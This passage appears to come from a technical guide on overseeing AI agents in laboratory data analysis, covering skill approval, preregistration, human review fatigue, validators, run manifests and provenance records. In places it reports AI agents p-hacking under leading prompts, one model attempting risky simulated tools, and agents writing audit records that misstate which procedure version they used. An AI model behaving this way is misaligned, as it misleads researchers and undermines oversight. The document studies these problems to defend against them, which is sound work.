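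Five test requests can reveal a broken skill but are too few to show that a skill is reliable. If an agent mishandles a fraction p of requests, and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.45 and n = 5, this is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so five passes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a skill that fails almost half the time. To rule out a failure rate above 5% at the same level, the laboratory would need 59 passes in a row.

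Yahoo has a comparable process, which Bakal (2026) describes from inside the company in *Knowledge Activation*. Its library had 87 skills, 79 for the whole company and 8 for single teams, and every change had to pass a quality review with several criteria. The maintainers merged 68 sets of changes in 57 days. Each skill cites the official source for its rules, so a reviewer can compare the two. A laboratory could do the same by citing the statistical paper behind the rule about summing counts. Bakal surveyed 67 engineers, who reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, but the survey did not measure how many errors the reviews caught.

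### The case for deciding before the result

Researchers have long committed to their methods in advance to limit their own later choices. In preregistration, they record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, usually in a public registry. In clinical trials, a statistical analysis plan does this in more detail, specifying such things as the main outcome, the exclusions and how missing data will be handled. Both make it harder to choose a method because of the answer it gives.

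Agents make this kind of choice easier, because they can do ten analyses in about an hour when a person might need days. Suppose the drug has no effect and a researcher asks for k different analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five analyses and 40% for ten. Analyses of the same six mice are not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but still above 5%.

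Approving a skill version gives only part of this protection. Version 1.3 requires counts to be summed for each mouse, but the researcher can still try different exclusions, cell types or genes. A plan can specify those choices too, but it serves as a commitment only if it includes the skill's digest and is timestamped before anyone sees the results.

A plan for an agent should also cover settings that an ordinary analysis plan doesn't include. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) is about studies in which agents replace human participants, but it identifies choices that also arise in data analysis, including the model, prompt wording and sampling settings. A researcher can try variations of each until one gives the desired result.

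*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter commitment. Researchers settle the procedure on current models, name the future models that would qualify, and run the final analysis on the first one released. They can't have tuned the procedure to a model that did not exist yet. The protection is incomplete, since at least one configuration still worked for p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) on four of the six models released after the preregistration. The commitment would also be awkward for a laboratory that wants to use a model it has already tested.

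### Experiments with many AI analysts

If agents all chose the same sensible method on their own, advance approval would matter less. Several recent experiments tested this by giving many agents the same data and question.

The largest study is *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026). They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, which covered red cards in soccer, the speed of programmers with AI help, and television news and political views. Every agent got the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, but chose its own data cleaning, variables and statistical model. They used five versions of the instructions, ranging from one that described the hypothesis as implausible to one that encouraged the agent to search for supporting results.

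A second AI system rejected about a third of the analyses as invalid. The rest still reached different conclusions, and on the political dataset they differed even on the direction of the effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset. Instructions that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Whoever approves a plan should therefore see the exact request to the agent, since a request to "find evidence that the drug works" could change the analysis without changing the skill.

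Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund and asked each to estimate six yearly trends. The table shows the spread of the estimates for four of those trends, measured as the interquartile range (the range covered by the middle half of the estimates) in percentage points per year. The last column gives the spread among agents that made the same choice on one disputed point.

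| Trend | Disputed choice | Spread, all agents | Spread, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or number of shares | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | Logarithm or raw value | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithm or raw value | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. A procedure that specified which measure to use would have removed nearly all the disagreement about volume. Fixing one choice would have done little to reduce disagreement about market efficiency, because agents still differed in many other ways. Someone writing a procedure can't easily tell in advance which choices matter most, so it is useful to test the procedure with several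 agents before approving it.

The agents did not correct one another. After written reviews from other agents, 42% changed their measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. When they saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had used dollars changed to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares changed to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports and had no analytical reason to switch.

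Human analysts also disagree. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) used the soccer data that 29 human teams had analyzed years earlier. It found that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' concluded that players with darker skin receive more red cards. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no. A researcher who ran an agent twice and got the same answer could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

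Some of the differences come from details that few plans mention. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that how the code sorted tied records could change which record counted as a person's first. The models wrote their code in one attempt, so agents that can run and revise code may behave differently.

Bertran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a written method helps. They gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the details the document left open did not change the conclusion. The test covered only one method and one dataset, and a vaguer method might have left more room for disagreement.

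No plan can list every choice, though. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their prepared list of choices. So a plan should also state what the agent must do when it meets an unlisted choice, such as stop and ask, or take the simplest option and record it.

If every agent in the laboratory follows version 1.3, their results will be similar, but nobody will learn how much the answer depends on that method. Gao and Xiao address this with a second approach. Some agents list the defensible choices for a published study, other agents rule out the invalid ones, and a program runs the remaining combinations. Before the run starts, a person reviews the setup, including which published result the agents will test.

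They applied this to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 each. The share of valid combinations that supported the published conclusion ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. In three papers, the agents rated a central choice of the original researchers as invalid. Experts might dispute the agents' validity judgments, but the approach suggests a reasonable compromise for the mouse study, in which the laboratory approves one main method and a few alternatives in advance and reports all the results.

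### How carefully do people review?

Approval helps only if the approver would notice a bad method. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can make that less likely. So can approval fatigue, in which people who have handled many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

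In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the test software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including all but 6 of those that the humans had caught, so adding the humans would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

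Automatic mode is now the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans, while Claude Science leaves it off for Enterprise organisations unless they allow it. In both, the check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, which doesn't cover testing 600 cells as if they were independent. A laboratory loses little by leaving such safety decisions to an automatic check, as long as it doesn't count them as approval of the method.

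Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so the first figure alone does not prove carelessness. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found an error, but that is also useful when the choice is about method.

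Setting rules in advance can protect less well than deciding case by case. In the randomised study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants answered permission prompts as they came up, and others first wrote their own permission rules. Those who relied on prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompt group. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points). A rule protects only against what its writer thought of, and so does an approved procedure.

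Review of finished work can weaken over months as well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last. Approvals of changes by human programmers in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

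Better code from the agents could also explain part of this, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving were also the ones who commented less. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. A laboratory with only one statistician can't rotate reviewers, but it can have an outside colleague check a few approvals each year.

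A careful reviewer may still lack the knowledge to find the error. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Version 1.2 would pass any test that checks only whether the script runs and returns a p-value. To reject it, the reviewer has to know that cells from one mouse are not independent.

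All these measurements come from software work, and how often scientists miss a flawed statistical method in an agent's plan is still unknown. The studies provide the strongest evidence against asking for many small approvals. They provide less evidence about a statistician who spends an afternoon reviewing one skill, and a laboratory that asks for fewer decisions can reasonably expect people to give each one more attention.

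### Replacing approval with coded checks

Bakal proposes to replace much human approval with validators. A validator is a script inside a skill that checks a rule and returns pass or fail. Validators can run before the agent acts, run during the work, or check the outcome. A skill could run without supervision if all its rules had validators. If only some did, a person would still need to check the rest, and a skill with no validators would need full human oversight. Bakal argues that validators apply the same rule every time, run in milliseconds and leave a log.

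An obvious validator for the mouse analysis counts the rows in the table that goes into the statistical test. There should be six, one per mouse. The validator would stop the cell-by-cell analysis of version 1.2, which has 600 rows, and would be as reliable on the thousandth run as on the first. No human reviewer in the studies above was nearly that consistent.

But this validator is too weak. An agent could randomly split each group's 300 cells into three sets and add up the counts in each set. The resulting table would pass because it has six rows. But each set would mix cells from all three mice, so the sets would differ far less than real mice do. The test would then understate the standard error by a factor of more than three, about as badly as version 1.2. A better validator checks that each row contains cells from exactly one mouse and that each mouse appears once.

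Even the better validator can be wrong for another study. If the laboratory samples each mouse before and after treatment, each mouse should appear twice, and the validator would reject a sound analysis. Someone therefore has to approve the validator, and that person needs the same statistical knowledge as someone who approves the skill.

In Gao and Xiao's project, an agent built a faulty placebo test. Such a test looks for an effect where none should exist, but the true effect had contaminated this one. The test would have produced plausible numbers, but another agent caught the mistake during code review. A mistake like this in a validator would affect every run until someone noticed it.

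Bakal's proposal is still useful even though people must approve the validators, because they decide once per version instead of once per run, which makes fatigue much less of a problem. A statistician can study one validator for an afternoon and try it on cases with known answers, including the random piles and the original version 1.2, both of which it must reject. The approval record can include the validator's digest and these cases. If the validator is inside the skill folder, the folder digest covers it too, but the skill's author should not be the only person to approve it.

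Bakal also claims that when an agent combines several skills, the combination inherits all their validators and is "safe by construction". That holds only for rules that someone has written as code, and only if the agent loads the skills that contain them. An agent that opens only one part of a split skill would miss the validators in the other part. Yahoo's deployment doesn't show whether the claim is true, because its survey covered the engineers' experience and not what validators caught or missed.

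Some decisions are hard to turn into code, and for those a skill can tell the agent when to stop and ask a person. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes putting these instructions in a "human gates" section of the skill file. The compare-groups skill could require approval before the agent leaves out a mouse. Written instructions alone may not be enough. Liu tested eight models with simulated tools that could take risky actions. With structured skills of this kind, six models never tried to use the risky tools, but Claude Opus 4.7 tried four times, compared with twice without a skill. The simulated tools blocked every attempt. The laboratory would also have to enforce its gate in software to make it binding, for example by having the test script reject a table with a missing mouse unless it finds a matching approval record.

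The two processing days need human judgment earlier. If someone had recorded the dates, a validator could compare them with the treatment groups and stop the run when they coincide completely. But the person who approves the plan should decide whether to repeat the experiment, drop the question or publish the result with a warning, preferably before the laboratory has processed any mice.

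## Recording the model, tools and configuration of a run

The run manifest lists the model, tools and configuration that an analysis used. Without this list, an analysis from June cannot be compared with an approval from May. The harness starts the manifest before the agent's first step and completes it when the run ends. The execution log may be thousands of lines long, but the manifest should fit on a page so that a person can read it and a program can check it against the approval.

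### A manifest for the mouse analysis

For the invented run in June, the manifest could look like this, with made-up names and shortened digests:

```
run: mouse-0617-01
time: 17 June, 09:12 to 09:31 UTC
harness: lab-agent 2.8.1
model:
  requested: examplemodel-latest
  served: examplemodel-2026-05-20 (all 14 responses)
  temperature: 0.7
  other sampling settings: not sent
  seed: not sent
system_prompt: sha256:a1c4...
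memory: off
skills_offered:
  compare-groups: sha256:66ff...
  cell-map: sha256:90be...
skill_files_used:
  compare-groups/SKILL.md: sha256:11aa... (read)
  compare-groups/scripts/compare.py: sha256:44dd... (run)
tool_descriptions: sha256:b7d0...
connectors:
  gene-names: reports version 1.0.0; 2 calls, results saved
environment: container sha256:d58a...; no packages added
inputs:
  counts.h5ad: sha256:e6f1...
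  mice.csv: sha256:07a3...
code_seed: 20260617
permissions: ask first; standing rule allows "python"
approval: compare-groups, 12 May, covers sha256:77ab...
```

Two lines show that the approval was for a different version of the skill. The harness offered the agent a compare-groups folder with the digest 66ff, which is version 1.2, but the approval covers 77ab, which is version 1.3. The harness had looked up the approval by the skill's name and copied it into the manifest. If it had compared the digests before the first request, it could have stopped the run.

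The agent never opened references/design.md, so that file isn't listed among the files used. The agent did run compare.py. An agent can run a script without reading it, so the harness has to log the files it executes as well as those whose text it passes to the model.

| Field | Where the harness can capture it | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and served | Its own request and the provider's response | The two can differ |
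| Sampling settings | Its own request | They affect how much the agent's text and code vary |
| System prompt and memory | The text, just before sending it | Either can add to the skill or contradict it |
| Harness version | Its own software | The harness decides what the model sees and what runs |
| Skills offered and files used | The folders at loading, then each file opened or run | The agent may have ignored a skill it could have used |
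| Tool descriptions | The list it sends to the model | The model chooses tools by their descriptions |
| Connectors | Their replies on connecting and at each call | Their owners can change them |
| Environment | The container or package manager, at the start and the end | The same script can give other numbers with other packages |
| Input data | The files, before the agent opens them | A file can change and keep its name |
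| Seeds | The request, and the analysis code | Random steps can't be repeated without them |
| Permissions | The settings in force and each decision | A blocked action can push the agent towards another method |
| Approval | The laboratory's approval records | It shows which decision the run relied on |

Some of these fields describe the design of the run and others describe what happened during it. According to *Provenance and archiving*, a guide to LLMRagent, this R package for studies with AI agents computes one digest over the declared design and stores the transcript separately. The declared design includes each agent's assigned role, its tools, the model and the settings. Changing the temperature or rewording a role changes the digest, so a researcher can use it to quickly find all the runs that had the same design, even if their answers differed.

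The guide also notes that the digest doesn't cover values that a tool function takes from the surrounding code when it is created. If a laboratory's tool drops cells with fewer than 200 active genes and gets that threshold from the surrounding code, somebody could raise it to 500 without changing the digest. The guide recommends writing such values explicitly into the design.

### Model names and sampling settings

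Providers often offer a model both as a fixed version, called a snapshot, and under a general name, called an alias. When a new snapshot comes out, the provider can point the alias to it, and the same request then goes to a different model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops standards for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives an example in which the first is "gpt-4" and the second is "gpt-4-0613".

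Requesting a snapshot by name fixes the model version, much as pinning fixes the version of a skill. The harness should still save the served model name from every response, because a run can involve many requests and an alias could switch to a different snapshot between them. Some runs also use several models. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, describes Claude Code token counts that are reported separately for the main agent, subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) and auxiliary requests. If a subagent with a smaller model wrote the statistical code, an auditor who saw only the main model's name would attribute the code to the wrong model.

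The provider's name can also be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to models from other companies. OpenTelemetry therefore treats the provider field as a best guess and suggests also checking the server address and the model names in the request and response. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can identify the model by computing a digest of its files, but a customer of a hosted service has to rely on the name in the response.

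Of the sampling settings, temperature is the best known. A model gives every possible next token a score, and if two tokens have the scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first against the second are

exp((z₁ − z₂) / T),

where T is the temperature. When the scores differ by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.1. The two tokens might be "sum" and "mean" in a line of code that combines the cells of each mouse, so the setting can affect the method as well as the wording.

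A manifest should distinguish settings that the harness sent from those it left to the provider, since the provider can change its defaults. Some services also accept a seed for the model's random choices. OpenTelemetry describes using the same seed as making the same result more likely, but identical settings can still give different outputs.

### Tools and connectors

The model decides whether and how to use a tool based on the tool's description. The harness sends these descriptions with the request, so they are part of the agent's instructions, just like the skill. If the owner of a connector rewrites "returns the current gene name" as "returns all known gene names", the agent may write different code to handle the result.

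A local tool changes when someone installs a new version, but the owner of a remote connector can update its server at any time without any sign on the laboratory's computer. The version a connector reports is weak evidence of whether it has changed. In Anthropic's Python kit for building agents, the connector's author types the version as free text, and the default is "1.0.0". The "1.0.0" in the mouse manifest may therefore mean only that nobody entered a version.

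A digest of the tool descriptions would reveal a reworded description but not a change in the server's code or database. To detect those changes, the harness has to save the arguments and result of each call. Suppose the gene-names connector translates identifiers into gene names, and its owner updates the translation table on 18 June. If a rerun then returns different names, the saved results from 17 June would show whether the connector caused the difference. A laboratory could also send each connector the same test query at the start of every run and compare the answers, although this only detects changes that affect the answer to that query.

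### Packages, data and seeds

The list of packages that Claude Science saves with each figure is a good start, but a container image covers more because it packages the software an analysis needs, including system libraries. The manifest should contain the image's digest, which identifies all of this software, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image, just as a model alias can later point to a different model.

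An image digest describes the environment only until the agent installs something, so the harness should list the packages again at the end and record any that the agent added. It should also record where each package came from. In Claude Science, an administrator can set a mirror (an internal copy of a public package collection), and according to Anthropic, this setting overrides the researcher's own. But if the administrator's address breaks certain rules, for example by containing an IP address, the app ignores it and uses the researcher's setting. Two people who request the same package may then get it from different places.

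Work on another machine needs its own record. Claude Science can send jobs to a laboratory workstation or computing cluster over SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer. According to Anthropic, these jobs run outside the app's sandbox, with all the access of the researcher's account on that machine. They use the software installed there, which the local package list wouldn't cover.

Input files need digests because people often correct data without renaming the file. In the mouse study, the most important file may be a small one, mice.csv, which lists each animal's treatment. Swapping two labels in it would put a control mouse in the treated group. If the agent gets data through a connector, the harness can save the response and compute its digest instead.

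The model's seed and the seed in the analysis code are different settings. The mouse comparison uses no random numbers, but the agent may first sort the cells into types with a method that does. A different seed could then move some cells to another type and change the counts. The skill can fix this seed in its script. If the agent writes the code, the harness can find the seed only by saving the code, and some code doesn't set one.

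### Settings that change while the application is running

People outside the laboratory may control some of the configuration in an organisation. According to Anthropic, when an administrator changes a setting for Claude Science, the change reaches each running app within a few minutes and applies from the user's next turn or request. Changes to a user's role can take up to 15 minutes. An app that can't connect to Anthropic's service keeps the last settings it received, and after 72 hours it pauses several features, including remote computing and connectors that users added themselves.

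Two colleagues can therefore have different settings at the same time, and the settings can change during a long analysis. If an administrator turns off a connector during the mouse analysis, the agent loses access to it on the next turn and may look for the gene names elsewhere. So the harness should record the settings at the start of the run, and each later change with its time.

Claude Science comes with featured skills and connectors, and app updates can add more, which are normally on unless an administrator has chosen otherwise. The "skills_offered" field shows when the agent could have used a new featured skill instead of compare-groups. For skills that users import from GitHub, a website for sharing code, the app records the Git commit, and each user decides when to import a newer version. The harness still needs the folder digest to detect edits made after the import.

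Memory is easier to overlook. Claude Science can save short facts about a researcher's projects and files and add the ones it recalls to later conversations. A saved fact such as "we leave out mice with fewer than 20 cells" could change the mouse analysis without appearing in the request or the skill. The mouse manifest has "memory: off". If memory is on, the manifest needs a digest of the facts the app added, and the log needs their text.

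A run can use settings from before it began. A developer who uses Anthropic's kit can start spare processes in advance so that sessions begin faster. According to Anthropic, a spare process keeps the connector and plugin settings from when it started, but loads the project's instructions only when a session starts using it. One run can therefore combine plugin settings from the morning with instructions from the afternoon. If the plugin settings changed in between, a harness that reads only the current settings file would record the wrong plugin settings.

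### Why the agent should not write the record

Some published advice relies on the model to produce this record. In *Stay traceable*, the journal publisher Frontiers gives researchers prompts to use. One, for the end of a session, asks the model for an audit record with the date, the tool, the "model/version (if known)", the tasks, the data, the sources and any uncertainties. Another asks for the exact prompts and the key settings.

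The model writes its answer after the work, from whatever is still in its input, and nothing ensures that the answer matches what happened. The software that carries out an action writes the log entry at the time of the action. If the request mentioned version 1.3, the agent could easily write that it had followed version 1.3, even though the harness's log showed that it had read version 1.2. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in papers written by agents.

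A model also lacks access to much of the information it is prompted to report. It can't observe its own temperature setting or snapshot name, so it can report them reliably only if the harness includes them in its input. Otherwise it may leave the field blank, which is harmless, or give a plausible guess, which can mislead readers of the record.

*Stay traceable* points out that a model can lose track of earlier instructions in a long conversation, and advises repeating them every 15 messages. A record that the model writes at the end has the same weakness. Some harnesses also replace older messages with a summary to save space, and a model that has only the summary can't quote the original prompts. The documentation of ClaudeCode, an independent programming library for controlling Claude Code, describes a separate message that marks where this compaction happened. A harness can save this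 marker so that an auditor knows which part of the conversation the model no longer had in full.

The agent's account is still useful. The Frontiers prompts ask which claims need checking and how to check the riskiest ones, and an execution log contains neither answer. Frontiers also tells researchers to keep their own version-controlled log. Someone who uses a chat website may have no access to the harness's log, so a dated note with the model name shown on screen is much better than nothing. In a laboratory with its own harness, the agent's account belongs next to the manifest, labeled with its author.

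Harness logs can be wrong too. A programmer might copy the requested model name into the "served" field, which would make every manifest look consistent. A simple way to test for this error is to request an alias whose current snapshot is known and check what the harness records. A harness also records only its own side of an exchange with a remote connector.

A harness can make such errors easier to find. The LLMRagent package, for example, saves each model call as a row with the served model, the token counts, whether the call succeeded, and a digest of the exact request. The archived log contains the same digests, so a reader can check that every call in the archive belongs to the run. The digests still match if the researcher removes private text from the archived copy, because the package computes them from the original. According to the package's guide, the archive can be inspected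 but can't be used to restart the agents.

### Traces and spans

Many harnesses can already export part of this record in the form that engineers use to monitor websites. A span records one operation, with its name, its start and end, and a set of named values called attributes. Most spans also have a parent, the operation that started them. A trace is the whole tree of spans that belong to one request. The first minute of the mouse run might look like this:

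```
invoke_agent mouse-analysis        09:12:04   19 min
  chat examplemodel-latest         09:12:05    6 s
  execute_tool read_file           09:12:11   <1 s
  chat examplemodel-latest         09:12:12   21 s
  execute_tool run_command         09:12:33   48 s
```

The third line would have the path of SKILL.md among its attributes, and the last would have the command "python compare.py". The tree is especially useful when several subagents work at once, because a list sorted by time would mix their commands, and an auditor might attribute a test to the wrong subagent.

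OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these operations and attributes common names, so that software from different companies can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes, and some match fields of the manifest:

| Needed for the manifest | In OpenTelemetry's list | When it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and served | Yes | When available |
| Sampling settings and seed | Yes | The seed only if the request has one |
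| Agent version | Yes | If the application provides it |
| System prompt | Yes | Only if someone turns it on |
| Tool descriptions | Yes | Only if someone turns it on |
| Tool arguments and results | Yes | Arguments come with a privacy warning |
| Skill version or digest | No | |
| Digests of data and packages | No | |
| Permissions in force | No | |
| Approval | No | |

The agent version is the closest thing to a skill version, but it has a different purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* leaves its content to the application and gives examples such as "1.0.0" or a date. If the laboratory changes a skill but keeps the same agent, the agent version will probably stay the same. A harness can add its own attributes for the skill digest and the approval, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

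The default settings suit monitoring better than auditing. They omit tool descriptions because these can be long, and recording software may shorten the system prompt or remove parts of it. The harness should compute the digest of the full text before the software changes it, because a digest of an altered prompt won't match the approved one.

Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. If a system keeps one trace in ten at random, the chance that it keeps the traces of all five runs in a small study is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A laboratory that wants to audit its analyses has to keep every trace. It also has to decide how long to keep them and how to protect the private data in them.

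### Are the conventions stable?

Reports conflict on whether these conventions are stable, meaning that their names will no longer change in ways that break existing software. Business Tech Navigator reported that OpenTelemetry had released a stable version, and CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) claims that the part covering requests to models stopped being experimental early in the year.

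OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support this. In April 2026 they still labelled the conventions for model requests and agents "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, found the same status in May. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, and its page *Moved* says the old pages are no longer maintained. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the new repository was also marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The project's blog post *Inside the LLM Call* describes the conventions as in use and under active development. A laboratory can use them but should expect the names to change. The new repository may add some of the missing attributes.

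Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions renamed the provider attribute from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", according to Greptime's list of releases. OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing recording software to keep the old names by default until a user opts in to the new ones. Two programs in one laboratory may therefore use different names for the same attribute, and a search for the new name would miss runs recorded under the old one. Including the version of the conventions in the manifest avoids this confusion.

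### What vendors log about skills

In late October 2026, Anthropic's Skills API still left customers to log skill use themselves. The log can be small, since a request can include at most 20 skills. For each request, the harness can save the skill identifiers and versions it sent and the model name returned in the response.

Claude Code provides more. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes three kinds of data that the tool can export through OpenTelemetry if an organisation turns this on: running totals, such as tokens and cost; a log entry for each prompt, model request, error and tool result; and traces, which link each user prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed. Traces are in beta and need a further setting. Running totals are of little use to an auditor, because a count of 40 uses of compare-groups in June doesn't show what happened in the mouse run. The log entries are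 more helpful, and each has a time and a number that gives its order within the session, according to Panther, a security-monitoring company.

Claude Code also logs an event when a skill becomes active. SquaredUp, which makes dashboards, counts these events by the skill's name and by what triggered it. Those two values would be the same for versions 1.2 and 1.3, so the laboratory's harness would still have to add the digest.

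According to the Claude Code documentation, the message that Claude Code sends at the start of each session lists the model, tools, connectors, permission mode, skills, plugins and Claude Code version. This covers much of the manifest, but it identifies skills only by name. A short program could read the message, find each skill's folder, compute its digest and save the result before the agent starts work.

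Anthropic's Cowork application exports prompts, model requests, tool use and errors for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *Monitoring* guide. Recent versions also record the permission mode and the verdict of the automatic safety check for each tool call. Anthropic says Cowork denies the call if the check can't run. A brief outage could therefore make the agent switch to another method, and an auditor would need the verdict to understand why.

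Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex can also export data through OpenTelemetry, but that its non-interactive mode, "codex exec", omits the running totals and its MCP server mode exports nothing. Scheduled analyses are likely to use the non-interactive mode. OpenAI may have fixed these problems since that report, so a laboratory should do a short test run in each mode it uses and check that the log contains every command.

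## Linking each result to the run that produced it

A run manifest describes a run, but people usually start from a result. A referee might ask where the mouse figure came from. The head of the laboratory might learn that version 1.2 of compare-groups is faulty and need a list of the figures to correct. Both need links between files, steps and people that a program can follow in either direction. PROV, the W3C's vocabulary for provenance, gives these links standard names.

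### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three core classes. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a script or a figure. An activity, such as running a script, is something that happens and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the head of the laboratory and the AI agent are both agents in PROV's sense.

| Relation | What it connects | In the mouse run |
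|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to its input | The test used the cell counts |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that made it | The results table came from the test |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to the agent responsible | The AI agent ran the test |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | The test followed from a model call |

The core of the graph for the June run has nine links. The file names are invented, and the digests are those in the manifest.

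```
drug-response.png   wasGeneratedBy      draw figure
draw figure         used                results.csv
results.csv         wasGeneratedBy      run test
run test            used                counts.h5ad (e6f1)
run test            used                mice.csv (07a3)
run test            used                compare.py (44dd)
run test            wasInformedBy       model call 2
run test            wasAssociatedWith   lab agent
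model call 2        used                SKILL.md (11aa)
```

Every link points back in time, from a result towards its sources. A program can follow the links from a figure to find what it came from, or follow them in reverse from a file to find everything made from it. A "used" link only means that the step took the file as input, so the graph would look the same if the script had opened mice.csv and ignored it.

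### Prompts, model responses and tool calls

PROV dates from 2013 and has no special classes for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them in an extension of the same name. In this extension, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature, and generates a response. When a tool execution depends on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects the two.

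The same graph contains the steps that involve no AI. Some agent software already saves prompts and responses, but usually in a separate log that doesn't link them to the data that went into them or the results that came from them.

Souza and colleagues built the extension into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording provenance. A developer adds a one-line marker above a Python function, and Flowcept saves the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the settings.

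The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible control settings, a scoring step rates them, and an agent that uses GPT-4o chooses one. The choice is included in the agent's input for the next layer, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the part.

The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated the real one. They demonstrated five kinds of query, such as finding the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. This shows that the graph can hold the necessary links, but they did not measure how often Flowcept would fail to record one.

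### A place for the skill and its approval

PROV-AGENT has no class for a skill or an approval. If a harness used it unchanged, the text of SKILL.md would appear only as part of a prompt, and finding every use of version 1.2 would mean searching the prompts for its wording. Souza and colleagues say PROV-AGENT could also hold details such as the version-control state of models and tools, but their first implementation saves only the agent's identifier and name.

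Among the older extensions of PROV, PROV-DfA comes closest to recording an approval, because it covers human actions in workflows that people steer. ProvONE comes closest to recording a procedure, because it adds details about workflows. Neither represents AI agents that steer a workflow.

PROV itself has a concept that suits a skill. A plan, in PROV, is an entity that describes the steps an agent intended to carry out, and the link between an activity and its agent can name one. The skill folder fits this definition well. PROV can also describe a folder as a collection with members, so the graph can connect the folder's digest to the digests of its files. The approval is then an activity of its own:

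```
run test             wasAssociatedWith   lab agent
                       (plan: compare-groups, 66ff)
compare-groups 66ff  hadMember           SKILL.md (11aa)
compare-groups 66ff  hadMember           compare.py (44dd)
approve version 1.3  used                compare-groups (77ab)
approve version 1.3  wasAssociatedWith   head of laboratory
approval of 12 May   wasGeneratedBy      approve version 1.3
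```

The test leads to folder 66ff and the approval leads to folder 77ab, so a program that looks for an approval of 66ff finds none. The program can detect the missing approval only if approvals are linked to digests. The harness in the June run looked up the approval by the skill's name, and a graph that linked approvals by name would falsely connect the run to the approval.

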